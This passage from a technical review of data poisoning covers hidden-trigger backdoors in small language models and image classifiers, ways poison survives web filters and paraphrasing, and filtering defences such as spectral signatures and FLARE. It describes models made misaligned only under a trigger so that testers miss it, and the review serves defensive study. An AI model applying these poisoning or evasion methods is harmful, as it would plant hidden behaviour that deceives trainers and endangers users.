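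Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data that show no sign of it. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of integers, so no training example contained a German word. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

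A student fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German, whether or not they mentioned Michael. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, the rate for questions that mentioned Michael rose from 0% to 98.7%.

Adding data also lengthens training, so the team trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. That student produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%.

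They also fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and returned to 0% when all of them were. The height of this peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs, with newly generated data and a slightly different training setting, gave 36.7% at the same share and peaked when 35% of the lists were poisoned.

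The effect does not depend on hidden signals from a teacher. In another experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. The clean examples were the same requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the book that people still use. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the share of general answers to Michael that sounded like a nineteenth-century person from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers it had counted as nineteenth-century in the Gemma runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

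An image classifier behaved the same way. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training set also had correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without that patch. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After the team added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, that rate rose to 60.5%, but the network classified at most 0.3% of the same test images as 7 when they had no patch. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate for patched images from 9.8% to 6.2%.

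The backdoor worked almost perfectly on digits from 0 to 4 with or without the extra clean data, but the clean data spread it to digits the attacker had never poisoned. Li and colleagues studied this situation, in which the attacker can reach only some of the classes. The result suggests that a trainer can accidentally remove that limitation for the attacker. If all the stamped pictures in the running example are frogs, adding clean frogs from a better source helps the model learn to distinguish the square from the frog.

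### How close the clean data has to be

Contrast data are clean examples of the same task and format as the poisoned ones, without the trigger or the unwanted behaviour. To test how close the match must be, Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the stated criterion for a task instead of doing it well. The trigger was an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Every training set had 970 examples, so the number of training steps was constant. They asked the student models unrelated questions under the same instruction and counted the misaligned answers, meaning those that were harmful or hostile to human interests. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

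| Clean data (80% of the training set) | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |
| The model's own honest answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |

The effect shrinks as the clean data becomes less similar to the poisoned task, and the mathematics problems had no effect. General instruction data alone gave 0% in the German experiment and had almost no effect in the bird experiment. The closest match in the bird experiment, modern names for the same birds, gave a higher rate than names of other birds.

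Unrelated data did not cancel the effect of contrast data that was already present. With 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, the German rate was 33.6%. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered it to 28.4% when the original model wrote the answers, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the instruction dataset. So varied tasks can weaken this kind of backdoor when they replace contrast data, though how much depends heavily on the answers used. A team would rarely want to replace that data, since examples close to its own task are usually the ones it needs most.

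Adding unrelated training data can remove misalignment that appears without a trigger but leave misalignment that depends on one. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions became misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. They then attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 examples of the reckless advice and added the same 30,000 instructions. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of prompts with the tag and at most 3.6% of prompts without it, so a tester who didn't use the tag would miss the problem.

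### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data and adds a penalty on large weights. Each example has a task feature u, for the kind of request and the format of the answer, and a trigger feature v. The amount of the trait, y, is 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. The fit chooses the two weights that minimise

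Σ (y − u × w(task) − v × w(trigger))² + λ × (w(task)² + w(trigger)²)

Both weights are zero in the original model, so the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to it.

This illustration uses invented numbers, with 100 poisoned examples, u = 3, v = 1 and λ = 1. The task feature is larger because a whole request in a fixed format presumably takes up more of a network's representation than one name. Any weights for which 3 × w(task) + w(trigger) = 1 fit the examples perfectly, so training picks the ones with the smallest penalty. Using the trigger alone requires a weight of 1 and gives a penalty of 1, while using the task alone requires a weight of 1/3 and gives a penalty of 1/9. The smallest penalty, 0.10, comes from a weight of 0.3 on the task and 0.1 on the trigger. An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the trigger without the task, so the model shows only a tenth of the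 trait.

If we add 1,000 contrast examples with u = 3, v = 0 and y = 0, the model with the old weights would predict 0.9 for each instead of 0, and the squared errors would total about 810. Moving the weight to the trigger removes nearly all of this error and raises the penalty only to about 1.

| Training data | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned examples | 0.30 | 0.10 |
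| The same and 1,000 unrelated examples | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The same 100 and 1,000 contrast examples | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| The row above and 100 correctly labelled examples with the trigger | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| As above, with 900 such examples instead of 100 | below 0.001 | 0.10 |

The unrelated examples in the second row have neither feature, so they do not affect the fit. For data without the correctly labelled triggered examples, Clarke and colleagues derive a general formula for the fraction of the trait that a prompt with the trigger brings out:

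L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The constant a is λ divided by the square of the task feature, here 1/9, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature, here 1. The factor q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. With P = 100 and C = 0, L is 1/10.01, or 0.10. Adding 1,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises L to 1/1.011, or 0.99. According to the formula, L peaks in a dataset of fixed size when half or less of the examples are poisoned, which agrees with the 30% and 35% in the German runs.

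The formula also explains why varied poison works better. If the poisoned examples have less in common, the task feature is weaker. With a task feature of 1 instead of 3, 100 poisoned examples alone would give the trigger a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.10. Yang and colleagues' spread-out images and Li and colleagues' poison from many classes fit this pattern, although neither paper tested the regression.

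The German models' internal states changed as this account predicts. The team measured how far fine-tuning had moved the student's internal state in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. Fine-tuning on poison alone caused a small shift on every prompt. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused a large shift on prompts that mentioned Michael and hardly any on the others.

Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a hypothesis, and it leaves out a good deal. It predicts that a model never learns the trigger from poison alone, but Gemma learned it from about 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data. The regression also has no optimiser, yet the German backdoor never appeared when the team replaced the usual adaptive optimiser with plain gradient descent. Its invented numbers make it far more sensitive than the real models, since ten contrast examples would bring the trigger's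 weight to 0.90.

### Correct labels on examples with the trigger

The last two rows of the table show the regression with a possible remedy, adding triggered examples with correct labels. These have the same features as the poisoned examples (u = 3, v = 1) but the opposite label (y = 0). No weights can fit both, so the fit settles near the average. With 100 of each, the trigger's weight falls to about 0.5. With 900 correctly labelled examples and 100 poisoned ones, it falls to about 0.1, the poisoned share of all triggered examples.

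In the running example, the trainer would stamp white squares on pictures of all ten classes and leave the labels unchanged. Ordinary clean data cannot have the same effect in any amount, because it contains no white squares. The number of stamped pictures needed depends on the number of poisoned ones, which the trainer doesn't know, but a few thousand would outnumber the attacker's 500 and make up a modest share of the 50,000 training pictures.

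However, the trainer has to know the trigger or guess it closely. If the squares are in the wrong place or have the wrong shape, the trigger feature in those pictures may be close to 0, which turns them into contrast data. Clarke and colleagues' digits show this on a small scale. Half of the digits without the trigger had a white patch the same size as the trigger in the bottom left corner and were correctly labelled, so that the network could not simply treat any white patch as a 7. The backdoor still reached 60.5%. In earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, attackers on language models also added normal examples containing only part of the trigger, so that only the whole trigger would set off the backdoor.

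A company that trains an agent could reasonably include clean tasks with many different dates, file paths and company names, since attackers have an obvious use for all of these, but it can't anticipate a random string or a sample-specific trigger in the same way. Few studies test the remedy directly, and the regression gives no evidence about how far a real model would generalise the correction from one file path to another.

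### Triggers that nobody planted

Variation within each class matters most for triggers that arise without an attacker. If nearly every photograph of one class contains a certain object or background, a model can learn to rely on that feature, and anyone who notices can exploit it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an example that requires no change to the training data. Because of how ImageNet depicts tennis balls, a small change to a picture of something else can make a model label it "tennis ball".

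*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for backdoor triggers in models trained normally on clean data. It found patches that caused consistent errors, as planted triggers do, and also sample-specific triggers. A text model downloaded from the web had similar weaknesses. The paper attributes these natural backdoors to problems in how people build datasets and train models. They complicate testing because finding a working trigger does not show that anyone poisoned the data.

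In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched popular datasets for everyday objects that appear alongside the things a model has to classify. They found enough images to train models with a physical object as the trigger, and these models behaved like those trained on photographs staged for the purpose. The trigger objects were already in the images, so checking for signs of editing would not have found them.

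*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* concludes more broadly that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger cannot in principle be distinguished from any other feature. For example, if an attacker makes hats common in the pictures of one class, the pictures are plausible and correctly labelled, so the dataset looks like one with an accidental bias. To remove only the planted features, a defender has to assume something about them, such as that they are unusually strong or rare.

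Here, adding variety within a class has nearly the same effect as adding correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger. To correct a tennis-ball shortcut, the trainer can collect properly labelled photographs of dogs, lawns and children with tennis balls, and of tennis balls in unusual surroundings. The trainer can anticipate these triggers because they are visible in the data, and can look for objects that occur mostly in one class. This should remove the accidental associations, but it does nothing about a white square that occurs only in poisoned pictures. None of these three papers varied the diversity within a class while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed, so the protection it gives against a deliberate attack remains unmeasured. Augmentation methods such as mixup and CutMix, which create variation artificially by combining training pictures, have been tested more.

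### Contrast data and a near-constant poison count

Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered, while Clarke and colleagues could raise a backdoor's success rate from zero to 72% by adding more of it. The regression is consistent with both results. As C grows, the last term in the formula vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/P), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In the worked example, going from 1,000 contrast examples to 100,000 moves the trigger's weight only from 0.989 to 0.990. A pretraining set contains a huge amount of ordinary text, some of it close to the poisoned documents, so Souly and colleagues' models were probably on this plateau from the start. Clarke and colleagues started from zero clean examples, where L changes quickly as C grows.

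The same limit implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, and there was one in the German experiment. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. Near this minimum, more clean data did weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists. Carlini and Terzis had seen the same pattern with images.

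Clarke and colleagues noticed that the threshold for the backdoor to work was near one poisoned example per batch, and that with 500 poisoned lists, smaller batches prevented it entirely. Trainers have reason to be cautious about copying this as a defence, because Souly and colleagues' attack worked with far less than one poisoned document per batch on average. For the 250 poisoned documents in their largest model to average one per batch, each batch would have needed about a billion tokens, far more than pretraining uses. Those documents showed the unwanted behaviour openly, whereas Clarke and colleagues' number lists carried only a faint trace of it, so the two kinds of poison may well have different thresholds.

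The effect of clean data also depends on whether the poison has a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on subliminal learning without a trigger, in which the transfer nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. In their own German runs, removing the names from every example reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. Contrast data can strengthen an association only with a feature that distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

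### Auditing a dataset in isolation

Whether the 5,000 number lists are safe depends on what else is in the training set. A team that checked a new supplier by fine-tuning a small model on that supplier's data alone would have accepted the lists, because they contained no German and a model trained on them gave no German answers. The backdoor appeared only when the training set also included clean lists of the same kind, which could have come from a supplier who had done nothing wrong.

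The test model has to train on the mixture that the team intends to use, or on a sample that keeps enough poisoned examples to have an effect. A 1% sample would contain 50 of the 5,000 lists, far fewer than Qwen3-8B needed. The tests also need to include whatever distinguishes one source from another, such as names, templates and system prompts, because the students behaved normally on every prompt without the trigger. Approximate triggers can give a partial warning. In the reward-hacking experiment, the student trained with 20% poison gave 15.7% misaligned answers under the exact instruction and 9.5% under a similar one.

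A hidden trigger could also arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of these has an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that model's field, because the field could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as contrast data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing the data. They have not tested this as a defence, though the nine runs without names are encouraging. It would work only for features that the team can recognise and do without, such as templates and user names, and not for a specialised model's subject matter, which has to stay in the data.

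These experiments used two small language models and a digit classifier, with poison that the researchers built themselves. Nearly all the language-model runs trained only a small set of added weights, and none involved pretraining. A team that fine-tunes a small model on data from several suppliers works under much the same conditions and has the most reason to test the mixture.

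## Filtering and rewriting data before training

Adding clean data rarely weakens a backdoor enough to matter, so developers have to remove or alter the poisoned examples before training. Those who train language models on web text already run several filters, but these are designed to remove low-quality text and catch poisoned examples only when they resemble it.

### A planted comment in a million web pages

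Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would get through these filters if an attacker posted it in comments on other people's web pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Each probability after the first covers only the pages that reached that stage. The team posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming them. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the documents in several open pretraining datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages. In the stored copies, they replaced comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, one of those datasets.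 The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages, assuming that the attacker comments on every page that has comments.

| Stage | Share that passes | Poisoned pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |
| Deduplication | no effect | 1,340 |

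The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%, and the whole chain comes to

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Extraction and filtering let through about 4% of planted comments, so the attacker has to do about 25 times as much work. That is a real obstacle, but an attacker could overcome it by automating the commenting.

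The 0.13% estimate could be too high or too low. The 3.4% used to calculate it counts all pages with comments, including some where strangers can't post. In a separate count by platform, only about 23% of pages with comment software had a form that worked without an account. Using that share would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, and moderation would lower it further. However, 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and the filters also discard most clean pages, so the poison would make up a larger share of the finished dataset. Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the Wikipedia figure is a share of a dataset that has already been filtered.

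The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, close to the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The filters score whole pages, and 37 words change a page's score very little, so they removed most of the poisoned pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. This probably also explains why the pass rate did not rise significantly when GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reworded the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

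### What each stage catches

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested four public pipelines on unwanted text that some website owners serve to AI crawlers. The text came from tarpits, which generate endless mazes of pages, and from Poison Fountain, a service that returns plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Neither plants a backdoor, but the results help show which properties of a page each pipeline stage measures.

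Extraction turns a page's HTML into plain text and drops menus, scripts and other clutter. It would stop an attacker who bought advertisements, because Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in more than a million ad slots on stored pages. It also removes pages that contain little except links. For one tarpit, the extractor in the FineWeb pipeline found no main text on 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Comments are ordinary text, so extraction keeps most of them.

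Heuristic rules measure features such as document length, the share of symbols and the number of repeated lines. They should catch a page filled with random characters, but not one odd phrase in a long article. Their results also depend heavily on layout. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format of one tarpit and filled it with meaningless generated sentences, and 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb's pipeline. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, 16.4% survived, although the text was just as meaningless.

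The language filter in Dolma 3 keeps pages that a classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be English and that contain at least two very common English words. Most of the pages it removed in the HALFLIFE test were presumably in other languages. The filter doesn't stop English poison on an English page, and even nonsense can pass. Zhang and colleagues found one tarpit page in the released FineWeb dataset, where the language filter had rated its nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence.

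A quality classifier scores pages by their resemblance to text that its developers considered good, such as educational writing, so it can score a careful imitation of such text higher than genuine pages. The classifier used for DCLM, another open dataset, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

Deduplication removes near-copies of whole documents. It reduced one tarpit's 179 archived pages to 55, because that tarpit served the same pages at many addresses. It removed none of the 14 archived pages from Poison Fountain, which generates new text for each request. It also did not remove the planted comments, because each was on a different page. Comparing paragraphs instead of pages might catch a comment repeated on hundreds of sites, though an attacker could avoid this by having a language model vary the wording.

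Zhang and colleagues also tested the filters on published backdoor attacks, comparing each poisoned dataset with its clean counterpart. Film reviews with a rare word as the trigger passed all three text pipelines at the same rate as clean reviews. Only a filter that removes high-perplexity text lowered their pass rate, by 3.4 percentage points, and the published pipelines do not include one. Across three attacks, the pass rates of poisoned and clean data differed by at most 6.4 points. Some poisoned documents passed more often than clean ones because the attack lengthened a short document or replaced a brief refusal with a fluent answer.

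Filters for code offered even less protection. StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Three annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code, and the share was 65.2% among the files that passed. The pipeline checks for problems such as overlong lines and automatically generated files, which this code doesn't have.

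### Rewriting the text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages as cleaner prose for training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this rewriting also removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison and, for each kind, collected between 257 and 310 poisoned documents that had passed the quality filters. They split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one separately in the style of Wikipedia.

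| Poison | What the team looked for afterwards | Documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the question after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims that one brand is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

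The pattern follows from how a model paraphrases. The rewriting model generates a new paragraph one token at a time, choosing tokens that are likely given the original content and the requested style. A meaningless string is very unlikely in encyclopaedic prose and adds nothing to the content, so the model usually drops it. An exact repetition disappears because it adds no information and a paraphrase changes the words anyway. But a claim that one make of car is more comfortable than another is the content of its paragraph, so a good paraphrase keeps it. A better rewriting model might therefore preserve more of the false claims.

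Rewriting can also break a backdoor without removing the harmful material. For the third kind of poison, rewriting deleted the trigger from about 93% of documents but left the harmful content in 70%. A model trained on these documents would have little chance to learn the trigger, but might still learn some of the harmful behaviour without it. Ordinary testing is more likely to reveal this defect than a backdoor.

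Rewriting would be less likely to neutralise the plain-prose documents that worked best against Hu and colleagues' agents, because a faithful paraphrase would probably keep both the attacker's rule and the file path that triggers it. Graf and colleagues found that two thirds of brand claims survived rewriting, but they did not test a rule of this kind, so their result is only a rough guide to how often one would survive.

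Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, show that poison can also survive rewriting when no single example contains a false claim. They told a language model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They discarded every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still developed a preference for the target. When asked for their favourite person, place or religion in 50 different ways, GPT-4.1 models trained on the Reagan data named him 80% of the time. The rate was 60% when GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer in the training set. For GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the Reagan rate from 78% to 24% but raised the United Kingdom rate from 36% to 52%.

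The team suggests that, during pretraining, models learn to associate a target with subtle choices of wording and framing. Paraphrasing one list of things people forget for a party changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", which removed the British wording but kept the choice of item. The same approach produced a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and the backdoor survived both paraphrasing and a filter given exact details of the attack.

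Simple filters are still useful against cruder attacks. On a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, Draganov and colleagues caught every poisoned example by comparing word frequencies with those in a normal dataset, and a language model judge also caught them all. On the subtle poison, a judge given a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of examples. Limiting how much data each source can supply may work better against this poison. In the version without a trigger, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000, so this attack depends on the proportion of examples that are poisoned, unlike the attacks in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

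### What is left after instruction tuning

Later training may still remove the effect of poisoned claims that get through filtering and rewriting. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text containing claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then ran instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and hold conversations, on clean data. For sentences the models had not seen, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the version favouring the attacker's company. The table shows how much higher this rate was than for a clean model of the same size when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

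| Parameters | Increase before tuning (points) | Increase after tuning (points) | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The last two rows are too close to zero to rank, because each score is based on only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. Lowering the poison rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, made little difference to the largest model after tuning. The increase was 2.3 points instead of 2.6.

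The attacker faced a trade-off in wording the poison. Claims written as a chat between a user and an assistant are easy to filter. Removing all the user and assistant labels made the claims harder to spot, and they still worked before tuning, but the largest model showed no effect from them after tuning.

These results are encouraging for preferences but may not apply to backdoors. Clean conversations can directly weaken a preference between two companies because it needs no trigger, but a backdoor's trigger may never appear in the tuning data. That could be why Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size.

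### Separating poisoned images by their representations

A different way to filter image datasets is to train a model on the suspect data and examine how it represents each example internally. A backdoored network has learned to detect the trigger, so poisoned images should produce a common pattern in its hidden layers that clean images don't.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter. For each class, the trainer records the activations of one hidden layer for every image and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each image then gets a score:

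score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

Here h is the image's list of activations, h̄ is the average for the class, and v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variation. The trainer deletes the images with the highest scores and trains again. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this works because, as a network learns to link the trigger to the label, the representations of poisoned images become more like one another than like those of clean images in the same class.

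In the running example, 5,500 images have the label "aeroplane", and 500 of them are stamped pictures of other things. Suppose the white square moves an image's representation by 10 units in one direction, while images otherwise vary with a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance in the direction of the trigger is then

1 + (500/5,500) × (5,000/5,500) × 10² ≈ 9.3

This variance is much larger than in any other direction, so v points towards the trigger. Stamped images score about 84 on average and real aeroplanes about 2. If the square moved the representation by only 2 units, the variance would be 1.3, and a natural difference between aeroplanes, such as sky or runway in the background, could easily produce more. With 10 stamped images instead of 500, it would be only 1.2, even if the square moved the representation by the full 10 units. The filter therefore works only if the network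 represents the trigger strongly and the training set contains enough poisoned images.

Against the simple attacks of the time, Tran and colleagues' spectral signature method often removed all the poisoned images. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's. Later work applied the method to source code, where corpus filters do little. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack configuration it tested reached an attack success rate of 100% with only 1% of the data poisoned.

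The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues leaves little separation between clean and poisoned images for the filter to detect. They ran the filter on their 800 clean and 100 poisoned images and specified which class to examine. At its default threshold, the filter flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, all 135 were clean, so deleting them would have left every poisoned image in the training set. For one pair, the filter caught nearly half of the poisoned images.

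Other attacks change how the poisoned images are labelled. In an all-to-all attack, each image with the trigger is labelled as the next class, so frogs are labelled as horses and horses as ships. In an untargeted attack, poisoned images get random wrong labels. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that networks learn these rules more slowly than a single-target backdoor, and that no single layer reliably separates the poisoned images from the clean ones.

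Their filter, FLARE, therefore uses all the hidden layers. Each layer of an image network produces many feature maps, which are grids that record where a certain pattern appears in the image. FLARE puts all the maps on a common scale and takes the most unusual value from each, which gives one long list of numbers per image. It compresses these lists and groups images whose lists are close together. Deeper layers tend to split clean images by class, so FLARE drops layers from the end until the clean images form one group. Finally, it divides the dataset in two and tightens the definition of "close" step by step. Poisoned images share a trigger and should stay together for longer, so FLARE flags the group that lasts through more steps.

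The table compares FLARE with activation clustering, an older method that uses only the last hidden layer, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 99.5% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Blended pattern, one target class | 0.0% / 6.1% | 100% / 0.02% |
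| Clean-label | 0.0% / 7.4% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Patch, all-to-all | 0.04% / 10.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Slight warping, untargeted | 0.3% / 9.9% | 80.5% / 0.1% |
| No poison | – / 7.3% | – / 0.01% |

Removing most of the poisoned images can be enough to stop an attack. For the untargeted warping attack, the hardest of the 22 that Hou and colleagues tried, FLARE left about 970 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the dataset. After retraining, the ASR was 1.8%, slightly below the 2.5% that the same trigger causes in a clean model.

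FLARE did almost as well against an attack called Ada-Patch, finding 92.1% of the poisoned images with 1.05% false alarms. Ada-Patch adds correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, which makes the network represent poisoned and clean images more alike. It predates FLARE and was designed to evade older filters, although Hou and colleagues call it an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew that FLARE examines every layer might do better.

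Hou and colleagues tested poison rates from 2% to 10%. The running example, at 1%, is below that range, and a dataset with 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions is far below it. FLARE also needs a model that has already trained on the poison. They report that it adds 180 seconds to 1,365 seconds of training, but retraining on the filtered data takes a second full run. They also describe an option that needs less compute, which uses the flagged images to train the backdoor out of the existing model and lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

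Filters of this type failed completely against Phantom Transfer. After spectral filtering, the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded between 36% and 78% of the time, depending on the target, which was no less often than after deleting a random tenth of the data. However, the test conditions were unfavourable to the filters, because every example in the datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean group for comparison, and the representations came from a general-purpose text model rather than one trained on the poisoned data.

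### What to filter, what to rewrite, and what it costs

For web text, the least disruptive change is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments during extraction or filtering them separately, and flagging pages with new comments since the previous crawl. Removing comments loses some real discussion, but it affects only a few per cent of pages and keeps the articles, whereas discarding every page that accepts comments would lose the articles too.

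Making existing quality filters stricter is a poor way to remove poison. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation through FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 0.3% of them, compared with 1.6% of Poison Fountain's imitation documentation. The same rule removed both: most words must contain a letter. A trainer who needs technical text would lose nearly all the genuine documentation and keep a larger share of the fake. C4, an older pipeline, kept about half of each.

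A language model used as a judge can assess content, but it also makes mistakes. Given no information about the attack, Draganov and colleagues' judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, and the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.57 against human annotators, who scored 0.92 among themselves. Judges are more useful for choosing which documents a person should read than for deleting documents automatically.

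Rewriting suits ordinary prose from unvetted sources. The trainer has to replace the original text with the rewritten version, because keeping both would keep the trigger. Source code, quotations, file paths and product numbers depend on exact characters, and a process that removes 93% of meaningless triggers will probably damage some of them. Rewriting can also change a layout that the trainer may have wanted to keep. Only about half of the brand claims that survived were still in question-and-answer form. Rewriting does little about false claims, so the trainer has to check facts or limit the data to known sources.

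With images, how much clean data is lost depends heavily on the dataset and the filter's settings. FLARE wrongly flagged 0.01% of clean images in CIFAR-10 but 2.89% in Tiny-ImageNet, a larger and more varied set. At the higher rate, the trainer with 50,000 photographs would lose about 1,450 good ones. Raising one threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the false-alarm rate for a clean-label attack from zero to 34%, and a setting of 0.05 gave 41% for an all-to-all attack. If a filter suddenly flags a third of the data, it is more likely to have a bad threshold than to have found that much poison.

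Even a filter without false alarms can reduce accuracy. In the clean-label test, the 5,000 poisoned images made up an entire class of CIFAR-10. FLARE removed all of them, and the retrained model's clean accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 94.2% for a model trained on clean data. This is roughly the accuracy to expect from a model that can no longer recognise one of the ten classes. Before retraining, the trainer should count the images left in each class and replace the missing ones, preferably from a different source.

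## Resizing images safely

Reviewers usually open the original training photographs, but the model trains on smaller copies. An image-scaling attack uses a photograph that looks harmless at full size but becomes a different picture when software shrinks it. Reviewers and filters that examine only the originals miss the picture the model trains on.

*Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting these attacks, gives an example from face recognition. The attacker disguises a picture containing the trigger as a photograph of an administrator. The full-size image matches its label, which names the administrator, so whoever assembles the dataset sees nothing wrong. The trigger appears only in the shrunken copy, which the label does not match.

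### Which pixels a scaler reads

Shrinking an image from 1024 × 1024 pixels to 256 × 256 turns each block of 16 pixels into one. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from the block and discards the other 15. Basic bilinear scaling averages two neighbouring pixels in each direction, so it uses at most 4 of the 16. Area scaling averages all 16.

An attacker who knows which pixels the scaler reads can change only those. The underlying problem is aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart cannot represent the detail between them and can produce a pattern that was not visible in the original. Anti-aliasing reduces the problem by averaging over a wider area before sampling.

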